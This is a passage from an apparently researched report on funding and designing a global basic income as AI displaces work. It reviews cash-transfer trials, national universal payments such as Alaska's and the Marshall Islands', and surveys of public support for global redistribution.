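Even a universal payment could be slow. Japan promised 100,000 yen to every resident, but many people waited months while local officials checked applications by hand. The Philippine government aimed to help about 18 million households, and local officials drew up lists of recipients and often delivered the money in cash. A basic income that people already received every month would avoid most of these delays, because the government could simply increase it. A later section discusses rules that would increase it automatically when people lose their jobs.

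The amounts varied widely. India paid 500 rupees, or about $7, a month for three months, while Togo paid up to about $20 a month. Many programmes elsewhere paid only once or for a few months. Informal workers were especially likely to miss out, because they earned too much for programmes aimed at the poor but had no unemployment insurance. Migrants and people without identity documents, a phone or a bank account also had trouble getting help. A global basic income would remove the income test that excluded many informal workers, but its administrators would still have to find and identify everyone.

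The pandemic is less useful as evidence about a lasting collapse, because world output fell by only about 3 per cent in 2020 and recovered the next year. Governments in rich countries could borrow cheaply because lenders expected workers to return to their jobs and pay taxes again. If AI had permanently replaced those workers, governments could not have counted on their taxes to repay the debt, and a payment meant to last six months would have needed permanent funding.

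The recovery also showed the risk of adding cash when goods are scarce. American inflation reached 9.1 per cent in June 2022. Economists disagree about how much of this came from government payments and how much from disrupted supplies and the war in Ukraine. But a 30 per cent fall in output would create far worse shortages than the pandemic did.

Banks, electricity and mobile networks kept working throughout the pandemic. Togo's programme could not have worked without them, because a person receiving mobile money needs a charged phone, a working network and a shop or agent that accepts the payment. A war or cyberattack that disabled these systems could stop a global basic income everywhere at once if all payments ran through one central register. Local copies of the register and reserves of banknotes would help people pay for whatever the shops still had. Where the shops were empty, governments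 would have to deliver food instead.

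## What trials and existing universal payments found

In trials, people who received regular cash without conditions kept working almost as much as before, and in poor villages many started businesses. But no trial has taxed its participants to fund the payments, as a permanent scheme would have to. A few governments have paid their whole populations, mostly from oil or mining revenue, but none has paid enough to live on.

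| Trial | Recipients | Payment | Length | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, long-term | About 5,000 adults in 44 villages | $0.75 a day | 12 years | Same total hours, more self-employment |
| Kenya, one-off | 10,500 poor households | $1,000 | Three instalments | No meaningful change |
| United States | 1,000 people on low incomes | $1,000 a month | 3 years | 1.3 to 1.4 fewer hours a week |
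| Finland | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month | 2 years | About 6 more days of work in the second year |
| Germany | 122 people living alone | €1,200 a month | 3 years | No change |

### Twelve years of payments in Kenya

GiveDirectly, an American charity that sends cash to poor people through their mobile phones, began the longest of these trials in 2018. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (*Universal Basic Income*, 2023) randomly divided 295 villages in two poor Kenyan counties into four groups. In 44 villages, every adult gets $0.75 a day (about $23 a month at market exchange rates, or $57 at purchasing power parity) for 12 years. Adults in 80 villages got the same daily amount for two years, and those in 71 villages got about $500 at the start. The remaining 100 villages got nothing.

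The researchers surveyed the villages after about two years. By then the three paid groups had received roughly equal sums, but only the 12-year group could expect another ten years of payments. In that group's villages, business revenue minus costs was slightly more than 50 per cent higher than in the unpaid villages, and there were 25 per cent more non-farm businesses. Nearly all of the non-farm growth was in shops. People did less paid farm work and spent slightly more time on their own businesses, so total hours did not change.

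Farm wages rose, and workers from outside the villages seem to have taken the jobs that villagers left. If every village in the world received the payment, farmers would have fewer outsiders to hire and would probably have to raise wages further.

People in the 12-year villages ate 15 to 25 per cent more protein and reported less depression. Their total consumption rose by about 5 per cent, which could be due to chance. They also felt less in control of their lives than people in the unpaid villages, which the researchers find puzzling.

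The single payment of $500 did at least as much for business as the 12-year income, while the two-year income did less than either. Banerjee and colleagues explain this with a model of a household that could open a shop for $2,900 (at PPP). A household with a lump sum of $3,000 can open it immediately. A household with 12 years of payments has to save first, and does so because it will have more money to put into the shop later. A household with two years of payments doesn't save for the shop, because the payments would stop soon after it had saved enough. If the shop costs only $1,450, all three households open it at once.

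The villagers' savings habits fit this explanation. Many belong to savings clubs, in which, for example, ten neighbours each put in $10 a month and take turns receiving the $100. People in the 12-year villages increased their club payments far more than people in the other groups did. However, the lump sum reduced depression only about half as much as the 12-year income did, perhaps because people who had invested it in a business had nothing to rely on if the business failed.

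These results cover only the first two years, and two of the five researchers are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly. An average village has 249 inhabitants, of whom 118 are eligible adults, so $23 a month per adult comes to about $11 per inhabitant. A global payment of $30 a month to every adult and child would be nearly three times as large per inhabitant. The trial's payments equalled about 11 per cent of household spending in villages that received no payments, so $30 per inhabitant would equal roughly 30 per cent.

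### What the money does to local spending and prices

*General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) reports a separate Kenyan experiment that measured how cash payments affected neighbours and shops. Across 653 villages, GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to 10,500 households with thatched roofs, a simple sign of poverty. Two-thirds of the villages received money in some areas and one-third in others, which let the researchers see how the money spread. At the peak, a year's payments equalled about 16 per cent of output in the villages that received them.

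Each dollar paid out raised local output by about $2.50. Households that received nothing were spending 13 per cent more after 18 months, mainly because they earned more in wages. Prices rose by only 0.1 per cent on average, and by less than 1 per cent even when payments peaked. Recipients did not work noticeably more or less overall. *Cash that saves lives* (Mullich, 2026), an article for GiveDirectly, describes later research on cash payments in rural Kenya, which found that infant mortality fell by 48 per cent. Women who received the money worked less late in pregnancy and just after giving birth.

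Prices hardly changed because local business owners had spare time. The typical shop or workshop was staffed only by its owner, and the average non-farm business had 1.9 customers an hour. A miller who spends most of the day waiting for customers, for example, can grind twice as much grain without working longer hours.

The figure of $2.50 does not carry over to a global basic income, which would have no outside donors.

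*Slackness, Openness, and the Anatomy of Cash Transfer Multipliers* (Kim and VanVuren, 2026) gives another reason for the stable prices, which is that villages can buy goods from outside. Idle capacity runs out if each village gets too much money, but outside supplies run out if too many villages get money at once, and a global payment would reach every village at the same time. The taxes that funded it would free up some goods, but not always the ones recipients want to buy. For example, a German family taking fewer flights would not make more maize available in Malawi.

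Kim and VanVuren predict that each dollar given in a GiveDirectly trial in Malawi will raise output by between $1.10 and $1.50. They get the lower figure by assuming that people can easily leave their fields to open shops. Suppose ten traders share 100 customers and two farmers join them. Each trader now serves about eight customers instead of ten, the shops sell no more than before, and two fields go unworked. They get the higher figure by assuming that people cannot switch, which also brings the model closer to the result measured in Kenya.

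Evidence from Malawi suggests that prices can stay stable even when payments are very large. GiveDirectly gave every adult in one area, Khongoni, the equivalent of $550, which it says doubled the local economy. According to the charity's summary, quoted by the blogger skybrian (2025), prices rose by about 1 per cent relative to surrounding areas, and the difference disappeared after five months. GiveDirectly's *Can cash accelerate the end of extreme poverty?* (2025) announced that the next trial would cover a whole district of 185,000 people. *High-Frequency Engel and Supply Curves in General Equilibrium* (Egger, Graff and colleagues, 2024) puts the planned payments at 60 per cent of the district's yearly output. Even a whole district can buy goods from its neighbours, however, which could limit price rises.

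### Trials in rich countries

OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped fund, ran the largest recent American trial. It paid 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 others who got $50 a month. The larger payment added about 40 per cent to the average recipient's household income.

*AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026) reports that recipients worked 1.3 to 1.4 fewer hours a week than the comparison group, or about 70 fewer hours a year. More than half of their extra spending went on essentials such as food, housing and transport. Their physical health did not improve significantly, and some of the gains in wellbeing faded after the first year.

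The researchers' 2024 paper estimated that recipients' income, not counting the payment, was about $1,500 a year lower than the comparison group's. The payment was $12,000 a year, so recipients earned about 12 cents less for each dollar they received. Their partners cut their working hours by about as much as the recipients did. The result contradicts both the claim that people who get free money stop working and the claim that free money has no effect on work.

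Finland's government ran its trial in 2017 and 2018. It chose 2,000 people aged 25 to 58 at random from those receiving basic unemployment benefit and gave them €560 a month, about the same as the benefit after tax. Unlike the benefit, the payment continued if they found a job, and they did not have to prove that they were looking for one.

The basic income had almost no effect on employment in the first year, which is surprising because it let recipients keep much more money when they took a job. In the second year, recipients worked an average of 78 days, about six more than the comparison group. However, the government had meanwhile introduced stricter rules for ordinary unemployment benefit, which affected the comparison group more than the recipients, so the basic income may not explain the whole difference.

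The German trial, whose results came out in 2025, tested a much larger payment on people who mostly had jobs. The campaign group Mein Grundeinkommen used donations to pay 122 people €1,200 a month for three years. All were aged 21 to 40, lived alone and had between €1,100 and €2,600 a month after tax, so the payment raised their incomes by 46 to 109 per cent. Recipients and the comparison group both worked about 40 hours a week, but recipients were more satisfied with their lives, saved more and were more likely to change jobs or study. Because the trial was small and its participants were young and lived alone, it is weak evidence about parents or people nearing retirement, who may have stronger reasons to cut their hours.

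#### American programmes in 2026

More than 250 guaranteed income pilots have run in 40 American states and the District of Columbia over the past decade, according to Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026). Many offer only weak evidence. In Brookline, Massachusetts, 53 residents of subsidised housing received $750 a month for a year. *Dozens of Brookline public housing residents got $750 a month* (Mureithi, 2026) reports that everyone who had been behind on rent caught up. But the figures come from a survey by one of the organisations that ran the programme, and the participants also received financial coaching. In nearby Somerville, recipients' incomes rose by more than the payments, according to *ITSA Newsletter* (Santens, 2026). Without a comparison group, a rise like that could come from work people would have found anyway.

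Programmes in the San Francisco Bay Area, with funding from Google, paid about $1,300 a month for a year. The results so far are anecdotal. For *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026), Marketplace interviewed Eli Tan, a New York Times reporter who followed some of the recipients. One recipient, a mother at community college, took in her own mother and sister after a death in the family and used the payment to help support them all. Others took their children to an amusement park for the first time.

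None of the trials with measured results recruited people because AI had taken their jobs. People who lose their jobs this way may respond differently from those who have always had low incomes. A payment of $1,300 a month nearly doubles the income of a single mother who earns $1,500, but it replaces only 16 per cent of the pay of a programmer who has lost a monthly salary of $8,000, and the programmer would still have to find work or sell the house. It is also largely unknown whether the benefits last (UBI piloters network, 2026).

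### Payments to whole populations

Universal payments by governments show something that trials cannot, which is how a scheme survives changes of government, falling revenue and inflation.

| Scheme | Amount per person | Size relative to income | Source of money | Effect on work | When money ran short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska, since 1982 | $1,000 in 2025 | About 1% of average income | Oil fund | No fall in employment, more part-time work | Governor halved it in 2016 |
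| Iran, since 2010 | About $45 a month at first | 29% of median household income | Higher energy prices | No overall fall | Inflation destroyed most of its value |
| Mongolia, 2010–2012 | About $17 a month in 2011 | About 5% of output per head | Mining revenue | No reliable estimate | Government ended it |
| Marshall Islands, since 2025 | About $200 a quarter | 6% of average formal wage | US-funded trust fund | Not yet measured | Not yet tested |

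#### Alaska

Alaska puts part of its oil revenue into a public investment fund, now worth more than $80 billion, and pays every resident, including children, a yearly dividend. The amount has ranged from $331 in 1984 to more than $3,000 in 2022.

The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had similar employment before the dividend began. They found no fall in employment, but the share of people in part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Some Alaskans probably cut their hours while others found jobs because people had more to spend. As in the Kenyan villages, the money did not come from taxing local workers.

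When oil prices crashed, Governor Bill Walker cut Alaska's 2016 dividend from about $2,050 to $1,022, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the cut. Although the fund has lasted for decades, the state constitution protects its capital but not the dividend, so politicians now decide each year how to divide the fund's earnings between the dividend and services such as schools.

#### Iran

In December 2010 Iran's government sharply raised the prices of fuel, electricity and bread, which it had kept very low, and compensated the public with cash. Almost everyone received 455,000 rials a month, then worth about $45. The payments cost about 6.5 per cent of national output, close to the 7.9 per cent of world output that a global payment of $100 a month would cost.

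The economists Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei used household surveys to test newspaper reports that Iran's cash payments were leading poor people to give up their jobs. They found no overall fall in work, though some people in their twenties may have worked less, and women and self-employed men may have worked slightly more. The payments were worth 29 per cent of the median household's income, which makes this the best evidence on a large payment to a whole country. However, higher energy prices also made households poorer, which gave them a reason to keep working.

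The higher prices did not raise enough to cover the payments, so the government made up part of the difference by borrowing and creating money. It also left the payment at 455,000 rials for more than a decade while prices rose. If prices rise at a rate *π* each year, a fixed payment keeps 1/(1 + *π*)^*t* of its value after *t* years. At 20 per cent inflation, that is 40 per cent after five years and 13 per cent after eleven. Iran's inflation averaged slightly more than 20 per cent, and by 2019 the payment was worth only about $4 a month at the market exchange rate. In 2022 the government introduced larger payments but excluded the richest tenth of the population.

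#### Mongolia

Before Mongolia's 2008 election, both main parties promised cash from the country's new copper and coal mines. The government set up a fund that began paying every citizen in 2010, and by 2011 the payment was 21,000 tögrög a month. The mines were not yet producing enough revenue, so the fund spent advance payments from mining companies and borrowed against future income, while inflation passed 10 per cent. The universal payment ended in mid-2012, and the government replaced it with a smaller programme for children.

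Alaska saved oil revenue for several years before it paid a dividend, whereas Mongolia spent revenue it had not yet earned. A global scheme that promised people a share of future AI profits would run the same risk as Mongolia's.

#### The Marshall Islands

The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country of about 40,000 people, introduced a national basic income in November 2025 called Enra, after a woven basket for sharing food. Every citizen living in the country can receive it, whatever their income. The money comes from a trust fund that the United States has largely financed under the Compact of Free Association, a treaty between the two countries.

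According to the IMF's *Republic of the Marshall Islands 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025), the government can withdraw up to 4 per cent of the account's three-year average balance each year and must divide the money equally, so the payment depends on how many people sign up. The budget for the first year was $27 million, or 8.1 per cent of national output. Johnson's *Marshall Islands abuzz over ‘UBI’* gives the first payment as $201.92. Enrolment then rose from 33,119 to 40,610, according to the Marianas Business Journal, and the second payment fell to about $160. These payments are close to an equal split of $6.6 million a quarter, which gives $199 each for 33,119 people and $163 each for 40,610.

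The government soon restored the amount with outside help. President Hilda Heine asked for more money because fuel and food prices were rising, and the World Bank added $1.6 million a quarter for the rest of the financial year, Johnson reports in *Enra bump up*. In August 2026, 40,714 people received $215.85 each, the highest payment so far, according to the Marshall Islands Journal's *Enra payment distributed*. The government wants to spend $32.5 million in the next financial year, which would keep the payment at about $200 a quarter.

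The fund grew from $1.04 billion to $1.39 billion in the 2025 financial year, according to the RMI Compact Trust Fund, and more than half of the increase came from a $200 million American contribution. The United States will pay another $100 million in 2027 and has scheduled nothing after that, according to Santens in *The Marshall Islands Just Quietly Implemented the First National Universal Basic Income*. From then on, if the government withdraws 4 per cent a year and prices rise by 2.4 per cent a year, the fund will have to earn about 6.5 per cent a year for the payment to keep its value.

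The three-year average delays cuts but does not prevent them. If the account lost 30 per cent of its value and did not recover, the amount available would be 10 per cent below its previous level in the first year, 20 per cent below in the second and 30 per cent below in the third. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, warns that poor returns could force the government to choose between the payments and spending on infrastructure or climate adaptation.

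The IMF wants the government to replace the scheme as soon as possible with one for people in need. It argues that a universal payment is hard to cut once people rely on it and uses money the country needs for other purposes. But it concedes that a universal scheme avoids missing poor people where officials have little capacity to check incomes. The IMF expects most of the extra spending to go on imports, which would limit inflation, although rents and transport could become more expensive.

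Nobody has yet measured the payments' effect on work in the Marshall Islands. The government also hopes they will slow emigration, according to RNZ's *Marshall Islands launches first universal basic income scheme to stop outward migration*. The population fell from 53,158 in 2011 to 42,418 in 2021, and Nematova and Ryu, in *Beyond Cash*, say it is an open question whether the payments will change this. An extra $800 a year is a small reason to stay when a job in the United States might pay $30,000.

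At the same 4 per cent withdrawal rate, a fund that paid everyone in the world $800 a year would need $166 trillion, or 1.3 times the world's yearly output.

Macau, the Chinese gambling centre, has paid its residents a yearly sum since 2008. Its savings allowed it to keep paying in 2020, when casino revenue fell by about four-fifths. Taiwan instead decides on each payment separately, so people cannot plan around the money. It sent every resident NT$6,000 in 2023 and NT$10,000 (about $320) in 2025 (Prochazka, 2026, *Taiwan is considering more universal cash. It should be permanent*).

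### Why trials and models disagree about work

Benzell and Ye's model predicts that a permanent payment of $5,000 a year would make American output 2 to 3 per cent lower by 2050, while most trials find little or no reduction in work. The results differ mainly because the model includes the taxes needed to fund the payment.

A payment gives people less need to work, and trials measure this effect. They don't measure the effect of the tax that funds the payment, which makes work less rewarding. In this example, workers already pay 30 cents in tax on each extra dollar, and a 10 per cent fall in take-home pay reduces work by about 5 per cent.

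| Global payment | Added flat tax | Worker keeps, per extra dollar | Fall in work from the tax alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 cents | 0 |
| $30 a month | 2.4 points | 68 cents | 2% |
| $100 a month | 7.9 points | 62 cents | 6% |
| $500 a month | 39 points | 31 cents | 33% |

The response could be weaker than this, but the pattern would be the same. The trials are fairly reassuring about a payment of $30 a month, because the tax missing from them would be small, but they provide very little evidence about a payment of $500 a month.

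A permanent payment would probably reduce work somewhat more than the temporary payments in trials did, because a recipient who quits a job during a three-year trial has to find another when it ends. In the 1970s, American experiments in Seattle and Denver guaranteed some families an income for three years and others for five, and husbands in the five-year group cut their hours more. Lottery prizes are another guide, because winners keep the money. David Cesarini and colleagues found that Swedish winners' yearly earnings fell by about 1.1 per cent of the prize, or $1,100 a year for someone who won $100,000. If that winner invested the prize and lived on a 4 per cent return, or $4,000 a year, earnings would fall by about 28 cents for each dollar of that income, more than twice the 12 cents in the OpenResearch trial. The true difference is smaller, since winners can also spend the prize itself.

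In Kenya, the trials may be a better guide than economic models, which usually assume that people can already borrow for any investment worth making. Cash makes more work possible for a villager who could run a profitable shop but cannot raise $2,900. Much of the world's poor population is in this position, but few people in Germany or Finland are. A global payment could therefore increase work in poor countries while the taxes that fund it reduce work in rich ones.

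Most trials also take place where employers are hiring, so they show whether people keep working when jobs are available. If AI takes over most paid work, it will matter more how people live when there are no jobs. The Finnish trial comes closest to testing this, because its participants were out of work for most of the year. They rated their satisfaction with life at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 in the comparison group. But fewer than a third of them answered the survey, and since the payment was about as large as the benefit it replaced, they may have been happier because they no longer had to meet the job centre's demands.

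## What surveys, votes and governments show about support

A global basic income would take more from many people in rich countries than it paid them. In surveys, most Europeans and about half of Americans accept such a scheme even after learning what it would cost them. However, no country has voted on one, and rich countries cut their foreign aid by nearly a quarter in 2025.

### A worldwide scheme that pays $30 a month

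Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025), in *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*, asked people about a plan called the Global Climate Scheme. It would cap the world's carbon emissions, make polluting companies buy permits at auction, and use the revenue to pay everyone over 15 the same amount. The working-paper version, *Attitudes toward global policies* (2023), puts the payment at $30 a month, assuming a carbon price of $90 a tonne in 2030.

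In early 2023 the researchers surveyed 5,000 people in the United States and 3,000 in France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom. Respondents read that the scheme would lift 700 million people out of extreme poverty, but that higher fuel prices would leave the typical person in their own country worse off by a stated amount. They then answered questions about who would gain and lose, with a chance to win a $50 gift certificate, and saw the correct answers before saying yes or no to the scheme.

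| Country | Stated net cost to the typical person | Said yes |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | €5 | 81% |
| France | €10 | 80% |
| United Kingdom | £20 | 74% |
| Germany | €25 | 71% |
| United States | $85 | 54% |

(The costs appear to be monthly, since a later survey by Fabre gives a similar American figure per month.)

Across the four European countries, 76 per cent supported the scheme. Support is lower where the cost is higher, but five countries are too few to show that cost is the reason. In the United States, 74 per cent of Joe Biden's voters supported the scheme, compared with 26 per cent of Donald Trump's.

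Fabre and colleagues argue that the personal cost does not explain why people reject the scheme. They described a national tax on top incomes that would give the typical person back what the scheme took. When respondents chose between this tax alone and the tax plus the scheme, 55 per cent of Americans and 77 per cent of Europeans chose both, about as many as had supported the scheme alone. But in this comparison the scheme still costs the typical American $85, because they would gain $85 from the national tax alone and break even with both.

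Support also depends on how the question is worded. In 2021 and 2022, 40,680 people in 20 countries answered a separate survey about similar policies. In the high-income countries, 84 per cent of those who took a side supported a global limit on emissions with tradable national shares. Only 49 per cent supported a global tax on greenhouse gases to fund a global basic income, when the question stated both the payment and the added cost. In middle-income countries, where most people would gain, 79 per cent supported the tax, although those samples overrepresented young, urban and educated people.

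Much of the support for the Global Climate Scheme may therefore be support for climate policy. When Fabre and colleagues asked people to write down its advantages and drawbacks, about a quarter mentioned the environment and only a tenth mentioned poverty. The surveys are weaker evidence of support for a payment funded by a wealth tax or a tax on AI.

### Tests for insincere answers

People sometimes give survey answers because they sound generous. To check for this, Fabre and colleagues used a list experiment, which hides each person's opinion. People in one group see a short list of policies and say only how many they support. People in another group do the same with the scheme added to the list. If the first group supports 1.2 policies on average and the second 1.7, about half of the second group must support the scheme.

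This method gave support of 52 per cent in the United States and 72 per cent in Europe, compared with 54 and 76 per cent for the direct question. The differences between the two methods are small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers also asked people whether they would sign a petition for the scheme and told them that the result would go to their head of state's office, but nobody had to sign anything. American support did not change significantly, while European support fell by 7 percentage points, to 69 per cent.

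To test whether the scheme would affect votes, the researchers also asked respondents to choose between two imaginary political programmes, one of which included it. Adding the scheme to a progressive candidate's programme raised that candidate's support by 11 points in France and made no significant difference in the other four countries. When the researchers drew up programmes at random, 60 per cent of Europeans preferred the one with the scheme, as did 58 per cent of Americans who were not Republicans.

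Support was less stable when people heard arguments against the scheme. Some American respondents read six drawbacks and three advantages before answering, to imitate a hostile campaign. Their support was 11 points lower, though about half still favoured the scheme. Fabre (2025), in *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries*, compares this with the fall in support for the Green New Deal, an American climate programme, after politicians began arguing about it. He argues that a fall of this size would still leave a majority for policies that three-quarters of people favour. That is true of Europe, but such a fall would eliminate the smaller American majority.

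### Whether people would pay

These tests suggest that most people answered honestly. But someone can honestly support a scheme in a survey and still vote against it when faced with higher fuel bills. Sceptics also suspect that people enjoy feeling generous (what economists call "warm glow") about a policy they never expect to happen.

Fabre tested this suspicion in 2025, in a survey of 12,001 people in eleven high-income countries, including Japan, Russia and Saudi Arabia. He told a random half of them about real negotiations on sharing money between countries, such as a levy on shipping. As a result, the share who thought large transfers were likely rose by 7 points, from 33 per cent. If warm glow explained people's support, that support should have fallen as the transfers became more believable. Instead, the share of global policies that people supported rose by 1 point.

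The result counts against warm glow, but the change in belief was small, and respondents did not have to pay anything. In the one question that involved real money, from the 2023 surveys, people could promise part of a $100 lottery prize to a poor person, either in Africa or in their own country. Europeans were as generous to Africans as to their fellow citizens, and Americans almost as generous. But with thousands of respondents and one winner, promising the whole prize reduced each person's expected winnings by only a few cents.

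Support for the Global Climate Scheme was also about 10 points lower in the 2025 survey than in 2023. Overall, 55 per cent accepted it, and in the United States 49 per cent did. A national version, which would leave the average person no worse off, got 68 per cent. Fabre told respondents that the typical person would lose $90 a month in the United States and €45 in Germany, and also how much prices would rise. The extra price information may have lowered support by letting people work out their own losses, or opinions may have changed. People who had not understood that petrol would cost more were 5 points more likely to accept the global scheme.

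Taxes on the rich were more popular, because most respondents would not have to pay them. Zucman's 2 per cent tax on billionaires had 81 per cent support among those who took a side. An income tax on the world's richest 3 per cent, with rates rising from 15 per cent above $80,000 a year to 45 per cent above $1 million, had 64 per cent. It would raise 5 per cent of world income to reduce poverty in poorer countries. At today's world output, that would be enough to pay everyone in the world about $63 a month.

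But people want to keep most of this revenue in their own countries. Fabre asked survey respondents to divide the proceeds of a global wealth tax among five uses, and on average they gave 17.5 per cent to schools, health care and renewable energy in low-income countries. If governments followed that division, Equal Right's wealth tax would fund a global payment of about $4 a month instead of $22.

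Few people think about global inequality unless someone asks. At the start of the survey, Fabre let people write freely about their concerns, their wishes, a neglected issue or the greatest injustice. The cost of living dominated the concerns and wishes, and even among the answers about injustice, only about 3 per cent concerned global inequality. A politician may therefore gain little by promising a global payment, even if most voters would accept it. The typical respondent also underestimated support for the scheme in their own country by 16 points, and politicians may make the same mistake.

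An agreement would probably begin without some large countries. An international version of the scheme was accepted by 68 per cent of respondents when its members produced 72 per cent of world emissions, and by 65 per cent when they produced only a third. Both figures are higher than the 55 per cent who accepted the fully global scheme. Fabre suggests that listing the participating countries made the plan more believable, or that the question made the costs less prominent.

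Fabre registered his hypotheses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to report only favourable results. He is also treasurer of Global Redistribution Advocates, a group that campaigns for such policies. About a quarter of respondents to the 2023 surveys thought the questions leaned left, and 8 per cent thought they leaned right.

### The Swiss vote and foreign aid

Switzerland held a national referendum on basic income in June 2016. Nicholson recalls in *Sorry Elon, universal basic income won’t solve the AI jobs apocalypse* that more than three-quarters of voters rejected it. The proposal left the amount and the funding to parliament, but campaigners had suggested 2,500 francs a month for each adult, about 80 times the $30 a month in Fabre and colleagues' surveys. Because the Swiss scheme was so much more expensive and its funding was unclear, the result is weak evidence about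 support for the smaller payment. It does suggest that a payment large enough to replace wages could struggle to win votes, even when all the money stays in the country.

Foreign aid is a closer comparison, because taxpayers pay for it and people abroad receive it. The OECD (2026) reports that its main donor countries gave $174.3 billion in 2025, or 0.26 per cent of their national income, down from 0.34 per cent in 2024. Aid fell by 23.1 per cent after inflation, the largest fall on record, and in June the OECD (2026) revised that figure to 23.3 per cent.

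The $174.3 billion in aid comes to $21 a year for each person in the world. Paying everyone $30 a month would cost about 17 times as much.

The United States accounted for three-quarters of the fall in aid in 2025, according to RTÉ's *International development aid fell by a quarter in 2025* (2026). It cut its aid by 56.9 per cent, and the OECD expects total aid to fall by another 5.8 per cent in 2026, according to Particle News' *OECD says global development aid plunged 23% in 2025*. Yet in Fabre and colleagues' 2023 surveys, 60 per cent of Americans wanted to increase aid and 18 per cent wanted to reduce it. Most of those who wanted an increase attached conditions, typically that the money must reach people in need. The cut shows that majority support in a survey gives aid little protection, but it does not prove that respondents lied, because Americans did not choose their government on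 this issue alone.

The Global Climate Scheme would also cost the typical American $85 a month, while American aid in 2025 came to about $7 a month per resident. In Germany, which has become the largest donor, aid came to about $29 a month per resident, so the €25 a month in the 2023 survey would roughly double what Germans already give.

A smaller contribution is more popular. In early 2026, 73.5 per cent of people surveyed in OECD countries supported giving 0.5 per cent of national output to governments in poor countries, and nearly as many supported giving it directly to the people there, according to *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*. Fewer, 59.5 per cent, said they would give 0.5 per cent of their own income. Someone earning $50,000 would give $250 a year, about a quarter of the $1,020 that the Global Climate Scheme would cost the typical American.

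If the donor countries gave 0.5 per cent, they would raise about $335 billion a year. That would cover the $304 billion cost of Sahoo and colleagues' targeted payments, but it would give everyone in the world only $3.40 a month. Present support, if real, would therefore fund targeted payments much more easily than universal ones.

### Job loss from AI and national politics

Polls give only limited guidance on basic income as an answer to job loss from AI. In a 2018 Gallup poll, taken long before today's AI systems existed, Americans split almost evenly on a basic income for workers who lose their jobs to AI, with 48 per cent in favour. Nicholson writes that polls now show most people would rather work, but gives no figures, and people can prefer to work and still want a basic income.

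In January 2026 the British investment minister, Jason Stockwood, told the Financial Times that people in industries that AI eliminates might need "some sort of UBI" and lifelong retraining (Rogelberg, 2026, *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional*). He had earlier suggested taxing technology companies to pay for it. Nicholson considers a UBI politically impossible in Britain, because even £400 a month for each adult would cost more than £200 billion a year, about as much as the National Health Service.

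Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said in March 2026 that an unconditional basic income could be part of the answer to AI's effects on work. By October he had dropped the term as too loaded but still wanted to examine the concept, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen*. He also wants to tax revenue from AI and spend the money on retraining and other changes to the labour market.

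In November a journalist asked the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, whether AI made a basic income necessary. Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* (2026) reports that Merz said he saw many disadvantages, but that AI would change work so fundamentally that the country would have to think about many of these questions. *AI, the Future of Work* (Mureithi, 2026), an article for BIEN, describes Merz as acknowledging that basic income deserves serious consideration, which is more favorable than his own words. The article also reports that the head of Germany's employment agency expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years and a similar number of new ones to appear. If that forecast is right, Germany will need retraining more than a permanent replacement for wages.

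All these politicians were talking about their own countries. A German office worker who fears losing her job has a selfish reason to support a national basic income, because she might need it. A global payment of $30 a month would hardly help her, and she would probably pay more into the scheme than she received. Fear of AI could therefore increase support for national schemes without increasing support for a global one. Fabre found that most people in rich countries think helping countries in need is the right thing to do, but only a minority think doing so is in rich countries' long-term interest.

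National schemes could also use up the AI revenue that a global one would need. Ioana Marinescu, one of the economists who studied Alaska's dividend, told Rogelberg she worries that people who profit from AI will later ask why they should pay for everyone else's problems. Countries that profit from AI could ask the same, so an agreement to share the money, like the Windfall Clause, would be easier to reach early.

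## How a global payment could be designed

Paying only the poor is the cheapest way to end extreme poverty, but a payment that already reaches everyone helps people sooner when they lose their jobs. Cash is more useful to most recipients than shares or computing power, although politicians may find it harder to cut a legal claim on shares. The proposals are least developed on what happens when a rich country stops paying, and on how to pay everyone exactly once without building a dangerous register of the world's population.

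### Everyone, the poor or displaced workers

Some people who worry about job loss from AI prefer a guaranteed minimum income to a universal basic income, because it costs less and goes only to those without enough to live on. Suppose 80 of a country's 100 adults earn $3,000 a month and the other 20 have no work. The government wants everyone to have at least $1,000 a month and funds this with a flat tax on wages.

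| Monthly figures | Guaranteed minimum income | Basic income |
|---|---|---|
| Gross cost | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Tax on wages | 8.3% | 41.7% |
| Income of someone without work | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Income of a full-time worker | $2,750 | $2,750 |
| Gain from taking a part-time job at $1,000 | $0 | $583 |
| Amount a worker keeps from $100 of overtime | $92 | $58 |

The basic income costs five times as much, but everyone has the same income under both schemes because each worker pays $1,000 more in tax and gets $1,000 back. Supporters of a basic income rightly reply that incentives matter more than the gross cost, but not all the incentives favour a basic income. It rewards people without work for taking a part-time job, but it also reduces what the 80 workers gain from working longer. The second effect may well be larger while most people have full-time jobs, though the first would matter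 more if AI left many people with only a few hours of work a week.

The minimum income's cost advantage also shrinks as jobs disappear. With 50 people out of work, it costs half as much as the basic income instead of a fifth, and the tax on wages needed to fund it rises from 8 to 33 per cent.

To run a worldwide minimum income, administrators would need to know what people earn. De Schutter (2026), the UN's former independent expert on extreme poverty, points out in *The Roadmap for Eradicating Poverty Beyond Growth* that most of the world's workers have informal jobs. Because these jobs are informal, no employer reports what they pay. Coleman (2025) cites an analysis which found that programmes for the poor miss between 44 and 97 per cent of their intended recipients. The statistical method that Sahoo and colleagues tested would miss far fewer, but only by also paying many people who are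 not poor. BIEN (2025) adds that targeted schemes with conditions humiliate recipients. The *Statement on the Second World Summit for Social Development* (2024), by the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, also urges governments to avoid excessive targeting and to drop conditions that discourage people from claiming.

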